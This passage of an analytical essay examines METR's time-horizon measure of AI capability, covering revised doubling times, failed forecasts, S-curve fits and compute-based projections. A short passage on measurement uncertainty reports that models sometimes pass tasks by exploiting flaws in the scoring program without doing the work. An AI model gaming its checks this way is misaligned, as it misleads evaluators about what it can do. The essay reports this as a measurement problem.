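Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits for each model. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, the expression inside σ has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which gives

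80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58 and roughly a 70% chance of success on a one-hour task. They also imply 99% success only on tasks shorter than seven seconds, which nobody should take literally. One of the paper's main authors says in a January 2026 METR note that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length.

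The 50% and 80% time horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. Getting better at very long tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers a model's 80% time horizon even if the model has not become worse at anything.

The last step is to fit a straight line to log h against release date. A time horizon measures human working time, not the time a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people.

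### Why 207 days became 89

METR released a second version of its task suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Some of the tasks it removed or changed were confusing, had scoring errors, or were easy to pass by cheating. METR also switched to different testing software, which made only a small difference.

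METR published doubling times for both suites and for several starting years. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row differs from the paper's 207 days because it includes models from later in 2025. Its two entries are not fully independent, since METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both.

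Reading down a column shows the effect of dropping older models, with the tasks unchanged. On the 2025 suite, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109, which means that growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average. Reading across a row shows the effect of new tasks, which cut the figure since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In doublings per year, the rate rises from 1.9 to 3.4 and then to 4.1. About two thirds of the apparent acceleration was therefore already present in the old suite, and METR's choice of tasks produced the other third. (The sets of models differ slightly, so the split is approximate.)

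The new tasks steepened the line by lowering its left end and raising its right.

| Model | Released | 2025 suite (minutes) | January 2026 suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

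From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. The new estimates for individual models generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but together the revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. One exception is a later version of GPT-4, whose estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks in either suite.

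The correction that followed had a smaller effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a modelling error, and the fix in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The 89-day trend contains about seven doublings between early 2024 and late 2025, so removing a third of one from the end lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

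*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite now contains tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original, and more open-ended ones. The doubling time is reportedly about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is between the January figures for models since 2024 and since 2023, so it is longer than the shortest earlier estimate but still shorter than the previous seven months.

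### A forecast for February 2026

Enough time has passed to test the original trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 fourteen months later, or 2.1 doublings at 207 days each, so the trend predicts a time horizon of about 2.8 hours for that model. A starting horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days give 2.5 hours.

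METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than four times the forecast. At the 207-day doubling time, models would not have reached 12 hours until April 2027, so they made 28 months of predicted progress in 14 months.

Some of the gap may be measurement error, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. But even 5 hours is well above the forecast. If we treat o1's 40 minutes as exact, the interval implies a doubling time of 64 to 147 days. Even 147 days is shorter than the lower bound of the paper's confidence interval, 166 days. METR had also changed its task suite by then, but the new suite raised its estimates for the 2025 models it retested by only 7% to 55%, too little to explain a fourfold gap.

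Farmer and Lafond's formula, with the yearly noise of 0.5 assumed earlier for the time horizon, puts 12 hours about two and a half standard deviations above the forecast and five hours one above. If the true value was near the bottom of METR's interval, the gap is ordinary forecast error, but if it was 12 hours or more, the growth rate has probably changed.

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024. This gives a time horizon of 5.3 hours for February 2026, which is less than half the measured value but just inside the interval, and a better forecast than the long-run trend gives. They trusted the recent trend less because it rested on only seven models from 2024 and early 2025. But they did report that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and that if the recent pace continued,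 a one-month time horizon could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026.

This is one forecast over a short period, and its failure does not show that the 89-day doubling time is right. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours on the January suite, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. Doubling every 89 days predicts a time horizon of about nine and a half hours for Opus 4.6, and doubling every 196 days predicts about seven. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours contains both.

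### Why the newest values are the least certain

METR needs both tasks that a model usually fails and tasks that it usually completes to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results did little to limit how high the estimate could go. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

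Adding long tasks reduced the uncertainty only briefly. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. For Opus 4.6 it was 5.5 times, and METR's progress report describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set the next record at roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, relays METR's caution that measurements at that level remain noisy. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could yet tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

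Money limits how many long tasks METR can add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, they would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

Partly for this reason, METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and it relies on estimates for the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are too high or too low as a group, METR may be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Suppose the estimates are twice the true times, and that this doubles the time horizons of the newest models but leaves those from early 2024 unchanged. Correcting the error would remove one of the seven doublings since early 2024 and raise the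 doubling time from 89 days to a little over 100. The error would have to be much larger to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. He doubts that the graph shows anything of substance. The sample is unusual, since most of the people had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But if a more typical group took twice as long on every task, every time horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer with METR's data.

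Cheating is another source of uncertainty. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and each choice is defensible. In June 2026, METR scored the runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all three ways, got three different time horizons, and did not regard the results as robust.

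### The case for trusting the slope

METR's January note accepts nearly all of this. It leaves open whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half, but still defends the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months.

Errors that affect all models by the same factor disappear from the slope. If METR overstates every time horizon by a factor c, then

log(c × h) = log c + log h

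and the whole line moves up without tilting. Many of METR's errors are roughly of this kind, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks flatters every model. The conventions for timing people work similarly. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make the tasks about 25% longer. In a forecast that is a third of a doubling, worth one month at 89 days or about two at 207.

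Even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the slope over the whole record, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. GPT-2's time horizon could be half a second or three seconds without changing the slope much. Such an error matters more over shorter periods, and the figures since 2024 depend on the long tasks for which METR has the fewest measured times.

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the date of a one-month time horizon depends on their data and methods. They changed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of error, by resampling the tasks, the runs or the models, or by multiplying each human completion time by a random factor. They also tried ten combinations of statistical settings. Almost none of these changes produced a doubling time much longer than eight months. The doubling time was 204 days when they required 80% success and 207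 days when they required 50%. The models had lower success rates on the messier tasks in the suite but improved on them at a similar rate.

Progress on other benchmarks has also been exponential, but at different rates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human times, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own suite. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest problems were too short, which would understate older models' abilities and make the trend too steep.

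Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked four measures for a recent speed-up and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of practice problems. The fourth measure, on which models work without external tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

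The acceleration is probably real for software, since it appears on both METR's old and new tasks and on other organisations' measures. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, nevertheless expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing budget that goes to reinforcement learning, or training on practice problems, and that this cannot continue once the share is large. The reported doubling time of 110 days in November could fit a modest slowdown or an unchanged pace measured on different tasks. Curves that level off can also fit the same data points.

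### Dates for a month and a year of work

The date formula needs a starting level, and Mythos Preview's 16 hours is the natural one. A one-month time horizon of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, gives these dates:

| Doubling time | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) |
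|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 110 days | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 |

The fastest and slowest rates give dates 13 months apart for the nearer target and 27 months apart for the farther one. If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 8 or 32 hours, every date moves by one doubling time, which is three months in the first row and seven in the last. So the doubling time matters more than the starting point here, even though METR knows the starting point at best to within a factor of two.

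Even the old doubling time now puts a one-month time horizon at 50% success more than a year before the 2025 paper's central estimate of mid-2029, because progress since then has been faster than the paper projected. Requiring 80% success makes the dates later. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon is just over three hours, which is 5.7 doublings short of one month. At 89 days per doubling, the 80% time horizon would reach one month in August 2027. At 207 days, it would do so in June 2029, no earlier than the paper's central estimate.

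These dates are for software and research tasks. The January note reports that METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. If computer-use time horizons grow as fast as the software ones, they trail by five to seven doublings, or 16 to 19 months at the fast rate and three to nearly four years at the slow one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two hours for software on the original suite, but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

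### Forecasters against the trend

People who forecast the time horizon itself have tended to guess too low, even when they knew the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026, made when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. The forecast's median was 24 hours, to allow for a recent acceleration, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours soon afterwards, and Mythos Preview passed the forecast's lower bound of about 15 hours in March, nine months before the deadline.

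The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel fared similarly with the 80% time horizon. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure for Mythos Preview that amounted to nearly nine tenths of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) that the median expert expected by the end of 2026.

Two forecasts that were too low over less than a year are weak evidence, and the newest values of the measure they predicted are also its noisiest. Still, they suggest that extending the trend line has worked better in the short term than expecting an immediate slowdown.

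METR's January note still endorses extrapolating the trend in a straight line to one month of work. Beyond that, it calls speculation about time horizons of months or years "fraught", mainly because the measure stops being well defined. Every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year time horizon could mean that a model can replace someone on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. METR has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges, so its data cannot distinguish between the two.

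The extrapolation he defends covers 3.4 doublings, starting from a time horizon of 16 hours. Over twenty years, the horizon would double 35 times at 207 days per doubling and 82 times at 89 days, so the two trends would end up differing by a factor of more than 10¹⁴.

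## S-curves: what the forecast becomes if growth levels off

The standard model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid. A forecaster can use it to calculate how long a ceiling would delay the forecast date for human-level AI, and how much data it takes to locate that ceiling.

### The logistic formula

Let y be the present level, L the ceiling and r the growth rate at the very start. Logistic growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up:

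growth rate = r(1 − y/L)

This gives the level at time t as

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when y reaches half the ceiling. Until then the amount added each year keeps rising, and afterwards it shrinks.

While y is tiny compared with the ceiling L, the bracket in the first formula is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time d of 0.693/r. When y reaches 1% of L, the growth rate is still 99% of its early value, but L is only 6.6 doublings away. The growth rate has fallen only to 90% of its early value by the time y reaches 10% of L, which leaves 3.3 doublings.

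Suppose the target is a fraction p of the ceiling. The logistic curve reaches it later than the early exponential trend would, by

delay = d × log₂(1 / (1 − p))

If the target is half the ceiling, it is reached one doubling time later than the exponential trend predicts. At 90% of the ceiling, the delay is 3.3 doubling times, and a target at or above the ceiling is never reached. Levelling off therefore delays the date only slightly unless the target is close to the ceiling or beyond it.

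The next table applies this to METR's time horizon, using invented ceilings. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026, with an early doubling time of 207 days.

| Ceiling | Present growth rate, as a share of the early rate | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | February 2028 | February 2030 |
| 10,000 hours | 99.8% | February 2028 | May 2030 |
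| 1,000 hours | 98% | April 2028 | never |
| 200 hours | 92% | July 2029 | never |
| 100 hours | 84% | never | never |

If the time horizon had a ceiling of 200 hours, it would now be doubling every 225 days instead of every 207. METR's original confidence interval contains both figures, so METR could not have detected the difference from its data.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

If an exponential curve and a logistic curve start out the same, the exponential is later higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of its ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. The exponential is 1% higher when p is 1% and 11% higher when p is 10%. It is twice as high only when the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, and even that gap is smaller than the factor of four spanned by METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 alone.

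Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker tested how accurately S-curves can be fitted to partial data. They generated artificial data from known logistic curves, added noise and fitted some 35,000 curves. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives their rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. By the halfway point, however, the quantity can double only once more before reaching the ceiling, and nobody knows any AI model's time horizon to within 10%.

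According to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), fitting programs also tend to set the ceiling too low, and noisier data make this worse. Modis compensates by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error.

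Modis also thinks a forecaster should expect an S-curve only when something multiplies and competes for a limited resource, as a new product does when it fills its market. The time horizon has no obvious equivalent. Money, electricity and chips limit the compute that goes into a model, but nobody knows what time horizon those limits correspond to.

### Aircraft speed

Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record, 41 km/h, in 1906. By 1965, when a Lockheed YF-12 reached 3,332 km/h, the record had doubled 6.3 times, or about once every nine years. Extending that trend would have given about 15,000 km/h by 1985 and about 320,000 km/h by now, which is eight times Earth's escape velocity. Instead, the SR-71 Blackbird, a close relative of the YF-12, raised the record to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it.

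Part of the reason is heat. When an aircraft's nose brings air to a stop, the air warms in proportion to the square of the aircraft's speed. At an airliner's cruising speed this adds about 30°C. At the Blackbird's top speed it adds about 440°C, which is too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed built the aircraft mostly of titanium. Going much faster would have required new engines as well, and governments had less reason to pay for them once satellites could take the photographs.

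Airliners stopped getting faster sooner, and at a much lower speed. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at over 900 km/h, almost three times as fast as the DC-3 of the 1930s, and today's airliners are no faster. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics, told the MIT School of Engineering that the main reason is that flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile. Modern engines, which save fuel by pushing a lot of air backwards gently with a very wide fan, also work best at lower speeds than the narrow engines they replaced.

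Faster passenger flight was technically possible. Concorde exceeded 1,300 miles per hour, according to Nautilus' *When Passenger Planes Surpassed the Speed of Sound* (2026), while the fastest airliners now flying reach about 700 at most. Only two supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, ever entered service, and airlines retired both. Physics was the main limit on record-setting planes, while airliner speeds were limited by what passengers would pay. An engineer who understood heating and fuel consumption could have anticipated both limits in 1965, but the speed records up to then showed neither.

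### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records on METR's original task suite, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

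A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

METR's researchers had also tried a sigmoid, and found an inflection point far in the future. The disagreement is likely due in part to how each side measures errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the time horizon in minutes. Measured that way, predicting half a minute for GPT-4 instead of five is a smaller error than being 5% off on GPT-5, so a handful of models from late 2024 onward determine nearly the whole curve. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison is also in minutes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge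 that it isn't fair.

They also proposed a second model, which explains why growth might look exponential and then stop:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from ordinary training, and "reasoning" is what it gains from learning to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. The fit to METR's results places the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

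The simple sigmoid failed almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the data, and METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, above the implied ceiling. That estimate was too uncertain to settle the matter alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its confidence interval, five hours, was above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among premature forecasts of a plateau, ahead of official projections that repeatedly showed solar power installations leveling off.

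The two-part model has done little better. It follows METR's old trend until July 2026, so it underestimated Opus 4.6 by the same factor of about four. The plateau it predicted for the summer isn't visible. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks that a program can check. However, a trend fitted over several years could hide a few months of slowing.

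The forecast by Ge and colleagues was specific enough to be tested and turned out wrong, but their broader claim survives because a sigmoid with a higher ceiling would also fit the new points. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are. The title of the ICML conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is more confident than the evidence warrants, but the paper also calls for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

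### Four curves through the same points

A more thorough comparison, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's January 2026 task suite with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's chance of success. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need to complete the task, but it also includes a random term because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve with a ceiling.

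All four fit the existing results about equally well. The table gives the average date when each reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals for the 125-year dates.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years | Interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
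| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | – |

The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Its date for one month is later than that rate would give if a month meant 167 working hours, probably because the analysis counts a month as about 720 clock hours.

The three curves without a ceiling give dates that differ by up to ten months for the nearer target and up to two and a half years for the farther one. Those differences are modest for forecasts that cover up to 18 doublings. The S-curve levels off before either target. Whether to allow a ceiling therefore affects the forecast more than any other choice, and the data don't determine which option is right.

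The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known. On a fifth curve, ability becomes infinite at a particular date. Fitting this curve hardly moved the date from the one assumed at the start, which is an even clearer sign of how little information the data contain.

A METR researcher replied that the January results leave out the oldest models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. Refitting with all the models did not show which curve fit best, but it revealed a kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve fit well.

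Epoch AI found the same kink with a different method. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. On the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This result is not evidence against a plateau, because none of the eight curves levels off.

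The shape of the trend also depends on the units. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's data to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially. But much of the rise from GPT-4 to early 2025 fell in that easier range, so the same number of doublings before and after early 2025 represents different amounts of progress.

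*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which each unit marks the same amount of improvement, as each degree marks the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, the same ability can appear to level off on one chart and accelerate on another.

### One S-curve after another

Even if every technology levels off, the overall trend may continue because a new technology can take over from the old one. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine. In AI, reasoning models arrived when the returns from making models bigger seemed to be falling.

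Suppose each new technology eventually multiplies the time horizon by G, and a new one arrives every T months. Over the long run the curves add up to exponential growth with

doubling time = T / log₂ G

If each technology gives an eightfold gain, or three doublings, and one arrives every 21 months, the time horizon doubles every seven months. If they arrive half as often, the doubling time is 14 months. Twenty years of seven-month doublings would take eleven such technologies. If each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all eleven do is 31%. A technology that arrives a year late delays every later target by a year, and if one never arrives, the trend ends, as it did for aircraft.

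Modis calculated that the handover is smoothest when the new process is about 3% complete and the old one is about 90% complete. The successor therefore has to exist already at that point, but it contributes so little that a forecaster would find it hard to tell apart from the many ideas that fail.

Ge and colleagues analysed what happens if no new curves start. They multiplied together equal logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. All the curves rise at first, and each one that levels off removes its share of the growth. With five curves, the doubling time rises to 1.25 times its original length after the first inflection point, then to 1.7, 2.5 and 5 times, before growth stops. Growth from a fixed set of improvements therefore slows in steps, and keeping the doubling time constant requires a new curve to replace each one that levels off. The current curve may already be levelling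 off if *METR Time Horizons* is right that the recent pace depends on reinforcement learning taking a growing share of compute.

For anyone who cannot model the next breakthrough, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has held for a years, the chance that it holds for at least another x is

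a / (a + x)

Counted from 2019, the trend is seven years old, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years and a 26% chance that it lasts another twenty. But the essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and reasoning models changed it in 2024. Counting from then lowers the chance of twenty more years at the present rate to about 9%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change, which could be a further acceleration.

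### When scores level off but ability does not

Scores on a fixed test follow an S-curve even if the ability behind them grows exponentially. If the time horizon grows exponentially, METR's formula implies that the success rate on tasks of any one length follows a logistic curve over time. With the steepness METR's figures imply for Opus 4.5, going from 10% to 90% takes about eleven doublings of the time horizon. That is about six years at 207 days per doubling, or a little over two and a half years at 89. After that, scores flatten because almost no failures are left.

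A test score that levels off near 100% is no evidence that ability has levelled off, because the score can't go any higher. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR wrote in March 2026 that its results become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve nearly all of the test tasks. A jump in the time horizon of a model that has outgrown the tasks is therefore not good evidence of acceleration.

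The opposite mistake is to assume that every ability keeps rising with the one on the chart. In its November update, METR also tested work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Each result measures an ability at a single date, so it cannot show whether that ability has levelled off or is still near the bottom of its curve.

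## Whitfill, Snodin and Becker: the trend if computing power grows more slowly

Anyone who fits an S-curve to the time horizon has to guess its ceiling. A forecaster can avoid that guess by forecasting something that drives the trend instead. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with computing power. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

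### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from algorithmic progress:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of growth, describes how A changes over time (∝ means "is proportional to"):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

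E is experimental compute, the computing power a company uses to try out ideas. The number λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up the discovery of better methods. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, an effect like the one Bloom and colleagues found in semiconductor research.

To get from these equations to a forecast, write g for a growth rate in natural logs per year. Effective compute grows at g(A) + g(C). If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

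g(Y) = γ × [g(A) + g(C)]

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

While E grows steadily, this ratio corrects itself. If A gets ahead, the denominator rises and A slows down, and if A falls behind, it speeds up. The ratio settles where numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which means λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

At the recent pace of compute growth, A gets halfway to this path within months. Finally, assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute. C and E then both grow at the same rate as the total, and

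g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R&D compute)

METR found that the time horizon grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch's estimates, and found that it also grew at a roughly constant rate. Since both rates were constant, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

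Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put γ at about 0.454, so with unchanged methods, doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much training compute. Their appendix uses an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these two values, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute, and the two lines on their chart have nearly the same slope.

Two steady trends don't show that one causes the other. The number of AI researchers also grew over those years, and a chart of it might have looked just as convincing. The causal claim rests on the two equations, and only part of that claim has been tested separately.

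### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and parallel lines for families built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models that each come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

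This gave 30 data points. They fitted one slope to all of them but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906), but the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data for their size than was efficient. To correct for this, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have predicted text as accurately. The R² rose to 0.949, though some levelling off was still visible.

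The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers do not call it decisive because it comes from only two model families. It also tests only the first equation. Comparing models built with the same methods cannot show whether better methods depend on experimental compute, a dependence that makes the forecast slowdown so large.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

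Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. After that, they kept spending growth at the rate of the last projected year. They also assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows.

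The model then projects a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for harder targets because they need more doublings after the slowdown starts. Suppose a target is ten doublings away, the doubling time is seven months, and compute growth halves after the fourth doubling. The first four doublings take 28 months and the other six take 14 months each, or 84 in all. The total is 112 months instead of 70. A target six doublings away would take 56 months instead of 42, and one four doublings away would suffer no delay at all. If compute growth falls to a share s of its old rate, then

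delay = doublings left after the slowdown × old doubling time × (1/s − 1)

This explains the paper's two results. If the slowdown starts in early 2028, the simple trend would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success about a year and a half later. A four-year delay therefore implies that compute growth falls to between a quarter and a third of its old rate. Reaching 80% success would take another 13 to 17 months at the old pace, and the slower pace adds roughly three more years to the delay.

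The 2033 date already looks too late, even if the model is right, because it starts from the time horizons of 2025. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026, they reach one month in February 2028. The slowdown begins at about that time, so it would now delay that target very little. It would delay a one-year time horizon more. If compute growth halved in January 2028, that date would move from February 2030 to the spring of 2032, and with a slowdown as sharp as the one in the paper, it would fall between 2034 and 2036.

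Over twenty years, the timing of the slowdown matters most. Spending would reach its limit in about six years, according to the earlier arithmetic, and compute would then double only about every 27 months. If the time horizon kept pace with compute, it would double 16 or 17 times in twenty years instead of 34. Starting from 16 hours, it would still reach about 700 working years, longer than any target a forecaster is likely to choose. If compute slowed to doubling every 27 months today, the time horizon would double only about nine times and reach about four working years.

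### Assumptions about labour and returns

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of both equations on the assumption that experiments limit progress more than people do. In an appendix, they test what happens if that assumption is wrong. They give labour about two thirds of the weight in producing new methods and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the ten-doubling example, reaching the target takes about 104 months instead of 112.

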